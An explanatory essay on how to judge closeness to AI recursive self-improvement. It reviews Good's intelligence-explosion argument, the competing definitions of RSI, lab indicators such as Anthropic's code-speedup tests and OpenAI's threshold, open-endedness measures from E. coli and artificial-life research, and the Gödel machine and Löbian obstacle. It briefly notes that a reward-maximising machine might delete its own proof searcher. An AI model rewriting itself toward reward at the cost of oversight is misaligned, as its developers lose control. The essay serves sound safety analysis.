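# How to Judge How Close Machines Are to Open-Ended Self-Improvement

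## What is open-ended self-improvement, and what would count as a sign of it?

Open-ended self-improvement is a process in which machines keep making themselves, or their successors, better at making further improvements, with no fixed stopping point. It is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. The idea is about sixty years old and was theoretical for most of that time. It became a practical matter in 2026, when the companies building the most capable AI models began to report that those models were doing a good part of the work on the next ones.

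Nobody has yet seen the full process of open-ended self-improvement. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that it had not arrived and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. How close it is has to be judged by markers, meaning observations or theoretical conditions that indicate the distance. Using them requires some agreement on what open-ended self-improvement is, and there is less agreement than the common vocabulary suggests.

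### Good's argument and the seed AI

The classic argument comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned in four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
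3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows almost by definition, because people designed this machine and it is a better designer than they are. The fourth step, which Good calls unquestionable, is a claim about pace, and nothing in the first three supports it. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and its successors score 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, with each gain half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 120.

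Good's argument for an explosion needs a further premise about how much each gain in intelligence increases design ability. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied one in 2010, the "proportionality thesis" that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Economists doubt that we can assume this. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good's sentence in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and reply that the explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if some other input limits the loop.

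Good had made the argument before, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). Good imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one at the level of a baby, then a baby Newton, and finally teaching the machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. Good again used the word "unquestionably", this time to predict that an explosive development in science would follow, far faster than any before it, and guessed 1978 as the date. But Good also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely.

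Good's later argument starts from a machine already far more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who popularised the term RSI, started instead with a "seed AI", which might be weak at first. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a survey of the field's vocabulary, quotes the definition of a seed AI as an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Each improvement to a seed AI would make it better at improving itself further. Human knowledge, by contrast, has grown faster and faster for thousands of years while the brains producing it have stayed much the same.

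Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to climbing a ladder. At each rung, the machine can find a certain number of improvements to itself. If it makes them all and is still not clever enough to find more, it stops. If the gains from each rung are always enough to reach the next without human programmers, the improvement is open-ended. Yudkowsky said he had no idea at what point improvement would become open-ended.

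A machine gets better at improving itself only when a change makes it better at finding the next change. Much of what is called self-improvement does not do this. A chess program that plays a million games against itself becomes far stronger at chess but no better at writing chess programs. An optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, can process its own source code. The first pass makes the compiler faster, but it still applies the same fixed set of tricks, so further passes soon bring no more gains. From outside, that first pass can look just like the start of a series of improvements. Even when each change does make the machine better at finding the next, the gains may shrink from round to round, as in the series that never reaches 120.

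### Three meanings of RSI

According to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, everyone agrees that in recursive self-improvement (RSI), what models can do feeds back into how fast models improve. People disagree about how much feedback is needed to count as RSI.

On the loosest definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI), any feedback counts. METR says the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk use the term this way. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did too in June 2026, when it said it saw early signs of RSI, "where AI development is itself accelerated by AI" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, 2026). The problem with this definition is that it covers so much. The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun, interviewed for Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), pointed out that people have for years used one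 generation of models to help write the code behind the next. Cunningham and colleagues argue that almost any technology since the dawn of humanity would qualify.

Favaro and Clark reserve the term for full automation, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human involvement. This far stricter test concerns who does the research and does not by itself show how fast the research goes.

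A third group focuses on pace. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, sets three conditions for RSI: models must keep producing better models, each generation must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the loop must keep running without losing efficiency to friction. Lambert expects too much friction for this, so he predicts large and disruptive progress that falls short of RSI. Cunningham and colleagues also focus on pace, but they gave up on the term RSI because they found it too muddled for technical use. They ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Whether this happens depends on how strongly each gain feeds into the next.

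Full automation and acceleration can each occur without the other. Progress at a laboratory with no human researchers might still slow down if the difficulty of making discoveries grew faster than its machines' abilities. Progress might also speed up for years at a laboratory where people still chose every project.

These senses are often confused, sometimes within a single news story. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw early signs of AI helping to speed up AI research, and called this recursive self-improvement. The same article included Clark's forecast of a better than 60% chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Because the early signs concern feedback and the forecast concerns full automation, the signs support the forecast much less than their appearance together implies. A month later, Anthropic was using the stricter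 definition.

One case shows how much the choice matters. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Favaro and Clark warn that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, and that nobody should read it as a real gain in training speed. But suppose a company did use an agent (a model that works through a task over many steps, with tools such as a code editor) to speed up its real training code, and then trained its next model with the faster code.

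This is RSI in the feedback sense, because an AI system helped make a better AI system. It is not RSI in the full-automation sense, because people picked the goal, fixed the measure of success and decided to train a new model. It is unclear whether it is RSI in the acceleration sense. That would require the new model to find a proportionally larger improvement than its predecessor did, without more staff or chips, and code that already runs 52 times faster has less room for improvement. The rise from 3 to 52 doesn't settle the question, because Anthropic ran the same test each time, so the later speedup did not build on the earlier one. The figures show that models became much better at a task that matters for AI research, but not that the earlier speedups made the later models better.

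### Whose self?

The word "self" is as hard to define as "improvement". In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what exactly it refers to, and there are at least three possible answers.

The "self" in self-improvement may be a single program that rewrites itself, as in Yudkowsky's picture of the seed AI. It may be a line of models, each of which helps build a different, better one. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls the line of models "easy" recursive self-improvement (RSI) and the self-rewriting program "hard" RSI, because a program that changes its own architecture must preserve its memories and goals. Or the self may be a whole company, including both people and machines, whose research speeds up as its tools improve. Clark has called this last version "prosaic" RSI, in contrast to a "maximalist" version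 in which a system designs its successor alone.

In 1962, Good wrote that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, and that the remedy was to let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He added that if several machines communicated closely enough, whether they were one machine or many would be a matter of definition.

The evidence to look for depends on what is improving itself. For a self-rewriting program, it is the program and its edits. For a line of models, it is who designed and ran each stage of the work. For a company, it is the pace of the whole organisation, which can rise through hiring or buying chips as well as through AI. Alignment Forum's *Recursive self-improvement*, a reference entry that grew out of the seed-AI tradition, includes an old expectation that self-improvement would be harder for systems not designed for it, such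 as neural networks. Today's leading models are neural networks, and most of the improvement happens outside the model, in the laboratory that builds the next one. Most of the practical evidence therefore concerns lines of models and companies.

### How companies make a model

We need a rough picture of how a language model is built to say which part of the work AI is doing. A modern language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Its makers first collect, filter and mix data, mostly text and code. In the first and largest stage of training, an automatic procedure repeatedly runs the network on this data and adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next fragment of text.

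Later training stages make this predictor useful. Salvaggio describes one of them, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is behind many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check. When an answer is right, the training procedure makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to it.

Full-scale training runs are expensive, so much of AI research consists of testing ideas for better network designs, data mixes or training rules in smaller experiments and comparing the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the aim as getting a new improvement into one of the company's core models. Researchers design the improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the most successful ideas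 into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. OpenAI sorts these activities into six phases, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running the training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. Favaro and Clark use a coarser split between engineering (code, infrastructure and overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting the results).

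Every loop of improvement needs an evaluator to judge whether the new version is better than the old. The evaluator may be a test, a proof, another model or a person. The researcher Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) that AI writing most of a company's code is not yet genuine recursive self-improvement. Yang argued that the process may stop after the first loop if the AI cannot distinguish its good output from its bad.

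### What a good marker must do

The markers in use are either theoretical or practical. Theoretical markers are conditions that open-ended self-improvement would have to meet. They concern whether there is always another improvement to find, whether a machine can be sure that a change to itself is an improvement, whether anyone knows how to build such a machine, and whether its gains compound. Practical markers are measurements of existing systems and the companies around them, such as the length of task an agent can finish, the share of research it carries out, or how much faster people work with its help. These measurements provide dated numbers, which the theoretical conditions don't, but the numbers may have little to do with open-ended self-improvement.

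A marker is most useful if it changes before the event it is meant to signal. OpenAI's safety rules set a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, and one of its indicators is a fivefold acceleration from one model generation to the next, sustained for several months. A critic calculates in *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before that indicator was met. The critic also objects that the indicator can't be measured as written, because the rules don't define a generational improvement or say how many months count as several.

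The hardest requirement is that the marker should not move for other reasons. OpenAI reports that in August 2026 the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. The rise coincided with heavier use of coding agents, but the company's computing power had also grown substantially, which allows more experiments no matter who writes the code. The amount of code produced has a similar weakness. OpenAI calls such figures easy to gather but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how they relate to research progress. Test scores can also mislead if the tests contain only problems with checkable answers. Salvaggio points out that reinforcement learning trains models on exactly that sort of problem, so scores can rise without a matching gain in the ability to choose a research question or abandon a failed approach.

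These requirements conflict. Code output and experiment counts change early, but they can change for almost any reason. The clearest evidence would be AI progress that sped up while staff and computing power stayed constant. But the leading companies keep adding computing power, so outsiders have to estimate what would have happened without it. By the time that estimate was reliable, progress might have been accelerating for some time.

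## How could anyone tell that improvement has no ceiling?

Open-ended self-improvement has, by definition, no fixed stopping point. This is the hardest part of the definition to check, because any record of progress is finite. Suppose a machine's score on some scale has risen by 10 points a year for ten years. That record fits a line that rises forever just as well as one that goes flat in the eleventh year. Another ten years of rising scores would rule out the second line, but not one that goes flat in the twenty-first year.

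Researchers can at least compare two particular curves, one with a ceiling and one without, to see which better predicts data they didn't use to fit the curves. Biologists have done this with bacteria.

### The E. coli experiment

Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment keeps 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in flasks where glucose is scarce. Every day the researchers move a hundredth of each culture into fresh medium, where it regrows over about 6.6 generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations so they can later thaw the bacteria and make descendants compete with their ancestors. Fitness is the ratio of the descendants' growth rate to the ancestors' during this competition.

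Fitness rose quickly at first and then more and more slowly, which might suggest that it was nearing a limit. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski tested this in 2013 with 50,000 generations of data. They fitted two simple curves, both of which slow down over time. One was a hyperbola, which levels off at a maximum. The other was a power law, in which the logarithm of fitness rises with the logarithm of time and which has no maximum. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the fitted equations, where w is fitness and t is the number of generations:

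- Hyperbola: w = 1 + 0.7007 × t / (t + 4431)
- Power law: w = (0.00515 × t + 1)^0.0950

The fraction in the hyperbola never reaches 1, so its predicted fitness always stays below 1.7007. The power law passes that level after about 52,000 generations and keeps rising.

Both curves fitted the data well, but the power law fitted much better. As a harder test, Wiser and colleagues fitted the curves to only the first 20,000 generations. The power law accurately predicted the later generations, while the hyperbola consistently predicted too little improvement. Lenski and colleagues then followed nine of the populations to generation 60,000 and ran more than 1,100 new competitions. The measured gain between generations 40,000 and 60,000 was 5.1%, compared with predictions of 3.9% from the power law and 1.3% from the hyperbola.

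This is strong evidence against the hyperbola's ceiling but only weak evidence against ceilings in general. A curve that followed the power law to generation 100,000 and then went flat would fit all these measurements just as well. Lenski and colleagues allowed for this, concluding that adaptation can continue "indefinitely—or at least for a long time".

Knowing why a curve has its shape gives better grounds for extending it than a good fit does. Lenski (2017), in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, points to two processes. Lineages with different beneficial mutations compete, which slows the spread of each, and a beneficial mutation raises fitness less in bacteria that are already fitter. A simple model of these processes produces a power law. It also correctly predicted that populations whose mutation rate had risen sharply would gain fitness faster. But fitness in any such model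 can rise forever only if beneficial mutations never run out, and whether they do is the point in question.

Even if there is no ceiling, progress may be very slow. Under the fitted power law, each doubling of fitness takes roughly 1,500 times as long as all the time before it. Bacteria at generation 50,000 would not double their fitness until about generation 74 million, which would take some 30,000 years at the experiment's pace. So evidence against a ceiling is not evidence of steady progress, let alone of an intelligence explosion.

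The choice of unit can also create a ceiling or hide one. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, compared fitness per generation with fitness per growth cycle, the interval between one transfer to fresh medium and the next. In a simulated population, fitness per cycle levelled off early while fitness per generation kept rising. In Lenski's real data, the two units show the same long-term trend but rank the 12 populations differently at almost every time point. Many AI tests impose a cruder ceiling because their scores can't exceed 100, however much the machine improves.

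### Activity statistics

Growth rate in a flask is a single quantity, but life on Earth has also kept producing new kinds of organism. Artificial life researchers build simulated worlds whose inhabitants reproduce, mutate and compete. They wanted a way to tell whether such a world was open-ended in this sense. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) proposed a test based on the idea that useful innovations persist.

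The user of the test first decides what to count as a component, such as a genotype in a simulation or a family of species in the fossil record. Each component gets a counter that goes up by one for every time step it survives. Three statistics follow:

- **Diversity** is the number of components present.
- **Mean activity** is the average reading on their counters.
- **New activity** measures how much comes from components that have only just survived long enough to look useful.

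Bedau and colleagues ran a "neutral shadow" beside each simulation to decide how long survival had to last to be meaningful. The shadow has births and deaths at the same times as the simulation, but it picks at random which individuals reproduce and which die. Only survival beyond what the shadow produces counts as a sign of adaptation.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where Bedau and colleagues found it |
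|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero | All neutral shadows; Echo at extreme mutation rates |
| 2: bounded activity | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo at moderate mutation rates, with frequent interaction |
| 3: unbounded activity | unbounded | positive | bounded | The fossil record since the Cambrian period |

Echo is a world designed by John Holland in which agents gather resources, fight, trade and mate. It never reached class 3. Tierra, a world of self-copying computer programs, didn't reach it either, according to *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* (Standish, 2000).

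Here, a statistic is "unbounded" if its highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, does not shrink to zero as time goes to infinity, so it must grow at least in proportion to time. No finite record can show what happens at infinity, so Bedau and colleagues had to infer the fossil record's class from its trend. They also acknowledged that recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones, which could make diversity seem to rise more than it did. The definition is so strict that the E. coli power law would count as bounded, since fitness divided by time shrinks to zero even though fitness has no ceiling.

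In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Carlo Maley tried to pass the test with the simplest possible worlds. In one of them, parasites spread across a grid of 256 by 256 hosts, and a new parasite could displace its neighbour if it matched the host at least as well. All three statistics rose, which Maley counted as a pass. But Maley stopped each run when half the grid was full, and with only 65,536 places to fill, diversity was certain to stop growing soon afterwards. Maley argued that Earth also has a finite number of molecules and life has not come close to using them up, so the fair comparison is with a world that is still filling. Even so, Maley called the success "underwhelming" and concluded that open-ended evolution must involve more than the test measured.

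In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, Channon did not accept that Maley's parasite world had passed the test, partly because it showed less new activity than its shadow. In Channon's own world, Geb, each agent is steered by an evolved neural network and can turn, move, fight and reproduce. Geb holds at most 400 agents, too few for diversity to grow without limit, but in most runs useful genes kept appearing and stayed, so mean activity kept rising. Bedau and colleagues had allowed for this route to unbounded activity but had never seen it. Channon claimed that Geb was the first autonomous artificial system to pass the test.

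Channon then looked for faults in the test and found two. The shadow drifts away from the run it is supposed to mirror, so it becomes a worse comparison over time. And when diversity is bounded, a single gene that survives forever is enough to keep the mean rising forever. Channon reset the shadow every thousand time steps and measured the median as well as the mean, and Geb passed again. But after the early stages, its agents' networks were so tangled that Channon found it practically impossible to identify the new behaviours Geb had produced.

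This did not persuade the critics. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, point out that nobody thinks Geb matches the creativity of nature. They add that researchers dispute whether survival shows usefulness, and that a growing stock of adaptations need not mean growing complexity. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) defends the test as the best one available, but notes that it ignores whether new activity builds on earlier activity. This is a serious gap for judging self-improvement. Most artificial evolutionary systems still plateau in complexity, according to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025).

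### Conditions for open-ended evolution

Soros and Stanley approached the problem from the other end. Instead of measuring what a world produces, they proposed four conditions that any world must meet if its evolution is to be open-ended:

1. Individuals must meet some non-trivial standard before they can reproduce. Otherwise the population can decay into triviality.
2. New individuals must create new ways of meeting that standard, as trees made giraffes possible.
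3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world, because no designer could foresee every opportunity.
4. The way the system represents individuals must not limit how large or complex they can become.

Necessary conditions avoid part of the finite-record problem. If a system fails to meet one, we can conclude without waiting that it will eventually stall. Condition 2, for instance, implies that a machine improved only against a fixed list of tests will stop improving once it has passed them all.

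This works only if the conditions are necessary, and Soros and Stanley tested just one of them. In their simulated world, Chromaria, coloured creatures search for a spot that matches their own colours. A creature that finds one plants itself there, can then reproduce, and becomes part of the scenery, so a new colour creates new spots for others. In the control version, creatures could not sense each other, which removed condition 2. Soros and Stanley ran each version ten times, for 50,000 reproductions a run. Every standard run spread into new colours and places, but no control run did. The creatures' paths varied about 2.5 times as much in the standard version as in the control when runs began with one starting creature, and 3.4 times as much when they began with another.

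The control runs are good evidence that, in this world, evolution stagnates without condition 2. The standard runs show only that evolution had not yet stalled after 50,000 reproductions. Soros and Stanley left open whether the four conditions together are sufficient.

### Novelty and learnability

The most precise recent definition drops the link with evolution altogether. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a paper from Google DeepMind, define open-endedness in terms of what an observer can predict:

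1. A system produces a sequence of artefacts. These could be scientific papers, aircraft designs or successive versions of a game-playing program.
2. An observer who has seen the first t artefacts predicts a later one, number T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's average error.
3. The system is *novel* if there is always a harder artefact to come. For every t and every T after it, some later T′ has ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
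4. The system is *learnable* if more history always helps. For every T, and every t and t′ with t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).
5. The system is open-ended for that observer if it is both novel and learnable.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate novelty and learnability with a student who follows a research laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, so the work is novel to them. It is also learnable, because reading each paper makes the next one less surprising.

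Three simple sequences show how the conditions work. The first repeats 1, 2, 3 forever. The second is pure noise, a series of fair coin flips scored +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The third is the running total of those flips. Suppose the observer knows the rule behind each sequence, makes the best possible guess, and measures error as the squared difference between the guess and the actual value.

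| Sequence | Error for item 20 after seeing 10 | Error for item 100 after seeing 10 | Error for item 100 after seeing 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flips | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Running total of the flips | 10 | 90 | 50 |

The repeating sequence is predictable. Each coin flip is unpredictable, but later flips are no harder to guess than earlier ones, and seeing past flips doesn't make them easier to guess. The running total meets both conditions. It can drift further over a longer stretch, so the error rises from 10 to 90 as the observer predicts further ahead. Seeing more of the sequence lowers the error for item 100 from 90 to 50.

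The definition excludes repetition and noise, as Hughes and colleagues intended, but it includes the running total, which involves no invention or improvement. They suggest that in practice it may help to subtract an estimate of the error due to pure chance. That would exclude the running total, but the observer would need to know which surprises were due to chance.

Hughes and colleagues judged three AI systems to be open-ended for human observers, each in a narrow domain:

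- **AlphaGo** learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its successive versions made moves that experts thought unlikely and won with them. People who studied those moves played better, but AlphaGo kept finding new ways to beat them.
- **AdA** learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants, and picked up skills in an order that a person could follow.
- **POET** trained a population of agents on terrains that changed in small steps as the agents improved.

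They argued for these verdicts from published results and did not measure any observer's errors. They also expected two of the systems to stop producing novelty. AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month of training, and POET's would stop once its agents could cross every terrain its format could represent.

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues concluded that foundation models, the large general models behind today's chatbots, did not meet the definition. Most had learned from a fixed set of data, so an observer who could model that data would eventually find nothing new in their output. The conclusion applies poorly to current models, which also learn from their own attempts at problems during reinforcement learning. Hughes and colleagues acknowledged that the argument might not hold for models retrained on new data.

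### Testing the definition

The answer depends heavily on who is watching. A mouse would find a series of new aircraft designs surprising but could not learn from them. An engineering student would find them surprising and could learn from them, while a far superior alien intelligence would find nothing new in them. Similarly, a player who already knew the perfect strategy for Go would find none of the self-taught programs novel, and an average player would eventually be unable to learn from them.

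The average player's case is a problem for anyone using this definition as a marker. If machines began to improve in ways that people could no longer follow, the process would stop being learnable for people and so would no longer count as open-ended. Hughes and colleagues accept this, and argue that nobody should build a system that improves beyond what its human observers can follow. That is a reasonable rule for designers, but people watching for runaway improvement could lose the marker when they most need it.

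Hughes and colleagues have two replies to the charge that their definition is subjective. First, once everyone agrees on an observer, experimenters can measure open-endedness by recording how well people, or language models standing in for them, predict the next artefact. Second, all sufficiently good predictors might eventually agree, if their predictions come to resemble Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable explanation of the data. The first reply is sound, though it leaves open which observer to choose. The second offers little practical help, because no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly and agreement may require a longer record than we will ever have.

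A finite record cannot show that a system meets this definition either, since novelty requires every artefact to be followed by a harder one, forever. Hughes and colleagues therefore also define a finite version, in which a system is open-ended over a stated span of time, about a month in AdA's case. Even this version needs some loosening, because no artefact follows the last one in the span. Such a claim can be checked, but it describes the past. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) makes a similarly limited claim about life on Earth, calling biological evolution "effectively open-ended" on geological timescales because the space of possible organisms is so large that we should expect continuing novelty. It also notes that researchers still do not fully agree on a definition, and that classifying a system as open-ended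 does not explain how it became so.

A deeper difficulty is that a system can produce novelty without getting better at improving. AlphaGo meets the definition even though, like a chess program that practises against itself, it got better only at its game. Improvement can also be endless without being novel. A computer that doubled in speed every year would improve forever, but anyone who knew the rule could predict its speed exactly.

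To detect self-improvement, an observer would have to compare the methods of improvement themselves, such as successive training procedures, by measuring how much progress each one yields for the same effort. The E. coli populations with raised mutation rates are a small natural example. The process that supplies new variants had changed in them, and the evidence for its effect was that they gained fitness faster than the others.

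## What does mathematics say a self-improving machine can and cannot guarantee?

A finite record of progress can't show that a machine will keep improving, but a proof might, because a theorem can cover every future version of the machine. Mathematicians have looked for such theorems since the 1940s. They have found a few guarantees, all with demanding conditions, and several proofs that stronger guarantees are impossible.

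### A threshold of complexity

The mathematician John von Neumann described two observations that seem to conflict in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and in general a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it as well as rules for building it. This suggests that each generation must be simpler than the one before, but living things have descended from far simpler ancestors.

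Von Neumann proposed that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complicated as themselves or more so, in a process that can become "explosive". He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of parts, if the parts were simple and came in one or two dozen kinds, but said he had no good estimate. He also had no definition of complication, which he described loosely as "the potentiality to do things".

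All of this was conjecture. What von Neumann showed was that at least one design escapes the decline. It has three units. Unit A can build any machine X from a coded description of X on a tape. Unit B can copy any tape. Unit C controls the other two:

1. C makes B produce two copies of the description of X.
2. C makes A build X, which uses up one copy.
3. C attaches the other copy to X and releases the pair.

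Now let X be the machine A + B + C. The machine and its tape then produce a copy of both. The tape doesn't need to describe itself, because A reads it as instructions and B copies it without interpreting it.

If the tape also describes an extra unit D, the offspring will have D even though its parent did not. The parent has built a machine more complicated than itself, but only because someone had already written the description of D on the tape. Von Neumann relied on random errors to produce novelty without a designer. An error in the description of D passes to all later generations, while an error in the description of A, B or C may leave the offspring unable to reproduce.

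So complexity need not fall from parent to offspring. But the construction does not prove that there is a single threshold, or that the descendants get better at anything. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* (2008) makes the idea of a threshold precise by assigning each machine a "generation rank". It proves that a threshold exists, and that in most cases the rank falls irreversibly from parent to offspring. But the paper is about the capacity to reproduce, not intelligence.

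### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose a similar threshold for AI in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it starts with a usable description of itself and can run that description to predict its own behaviour. They call this ability introspection and do not claim that it involves consciousness.

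The model is a program that reads its own source code, simulates it for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a modified successor, which then does the same. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that programs with access to their own code exist.

Zhang and colleagues prove that such a program can turn into any other program through some series of edits. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change, so it does not show whether the program would get better. They also prove, conversely, that a self-contained program that can make any edit anywhere in its own code must have this introspective structure.

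The converse gives the conjecture less support than it seems to, because a machine might improve for a very long time without being able to make every possible edit. The proof also leaves out systems that receive their own code from outside, such as those at AI companies. A model's weights and training code sit in files that an agent can open and copy, so a line of models can improve even if no model contains a description of itself. Such a system still depends on external support, as Zhang and colleagues would say, but that doesn't limit how far the company's models can improve.

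Zhang and colleagues think current models show only "quasi-introspection", a patchy and unreliable self-knowledge. They present this as a judgement about how today's models are built, not as a consequence of the theorems. The evidence they review is mixed. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, but Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models and found no such privileged access. Zhang and colleagues give no way to measure how far a model is from the threshold, so the threshold is hard to use as a marker.

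### The Gödel machine

Von Neumann's machine cannot tell a good change from a bad one. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a machine that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how mathematical statements can refer to themselves. It works as follows:

1. The initial program has two parts that run side by side. A problem solver deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm. A proof searcher looks for useful rewrites.
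2. The program contains axioms, written in a formal language. They describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, what is known about the environment, the program's own starting code, and the goal. The goal is usually to maximise the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.
3. The proof searcher tries out small programs that write proofs. These programs also propose rewrites, which may alter any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher.
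4. The machine carries out a rewrite only when it has a proof that, at a stated time, expected reward is higher if it makes the rewrite than if it carries on unchanged.

Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite that passes this test is "globally optimal". The argument depends on comparing the rewrite with continuing to search, which includes any better rewrite the machine's present searcher might find later. Suppose a machine's expected total reward is 100 if it never changes and 120 if it makes a particular rewrite now. If further searching would raise the expected total to 130, the statement required to justify the rewrite is false, and the machine keeps searching.

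This sense of "optimal" is narrower than the word suggests, because a better proof searcher might have found a much better rewrite. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the axioms. If they describe the world falsely, a valid proof can lead the machine to make a harmful change.

The machine is not guaranteed to keep improving. Schmidhuber describes an environment in which repeating one action as fast as possible earns the most reward. There the machine might maximise its reward by deleting most of its software, including the proof searcher, which would end its self-improvement.

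The Gödel machine has not become a practical system, partly because finding proofs takes so much computation. Schmidhuber's searcher can divide its time so that each extra bit in a proof-writing program halves the program's share. A program of 100 bits then gets about one part in 10^30 of the time. The search is optimal in that it is slower than the best method by only a constant factor, but here that factor is about 10^30. Schmidhuber expects the machine to reduce such factors by rewriting its searcher. It would have to find the first of those rewrites with the slow searcher, unless its designers had built in good guidance on where to search.

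A harder problem is that most useful changes to an AI system have no known proof that they help. There are exceptions, such as Schmidhuber's example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, which will almost certainly save more time than it takes to install. But nobody can write down axioms that imply a new training method will make a neural network better at programming, so researchers find out by training the network and testing it. Gödel's incompleteness theorem adds a limit in principle. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited time would have to pass over some real improvements.

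Schmidhuber is not troubled by this because, he argues, where no proof exists "humans cannot do much either". This seems wrong. Engineers constantly adopt changes that they can't prove useful but that worked when they tried them. Schmidhuber's own earlier programs did much the same, undoing any self-modification that had not been followed by faster reward. Later systems named after the Gödel machine also use tests instead of proofs. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, from Sakana AI, describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code to do better on programming tasks.

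### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Even if proofs were easy to produce, a machine that relied on them would have trouble approving a successor that reasons as strongly as it does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, named this the Löbian obstacle. They studied agents that build successors very similar to themselves, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

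An agent might act only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is good. If it is considering a successor that would follow the same rule and also use T, it can't check all the successor's actions in advance, because the successor will meet new situations and find new proofs. It instead needs to prove in general that any action T proves to be good really is good.

Write □φ for "T proves φ". The agent then has to prove □φ → φ for every statement φ of the form "this action is good". That looks like a modest requirement, but a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that it is not. For any system T that includes ordinary arithmetic and has a mechanical list of axioms:

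If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. An agent that used T to prove that conditional for every φ could therefore prove everything, including that 0 = 1 and that every harmful action is good.

The theorem follows from another of Gödel's results, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ.
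2. Add to T the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged system can now prove that T does not prove φ.
3. If T does not prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction. So the enlarged system can prove its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. T and "φ is false" therefore contradict each other, which means that T proves φ.

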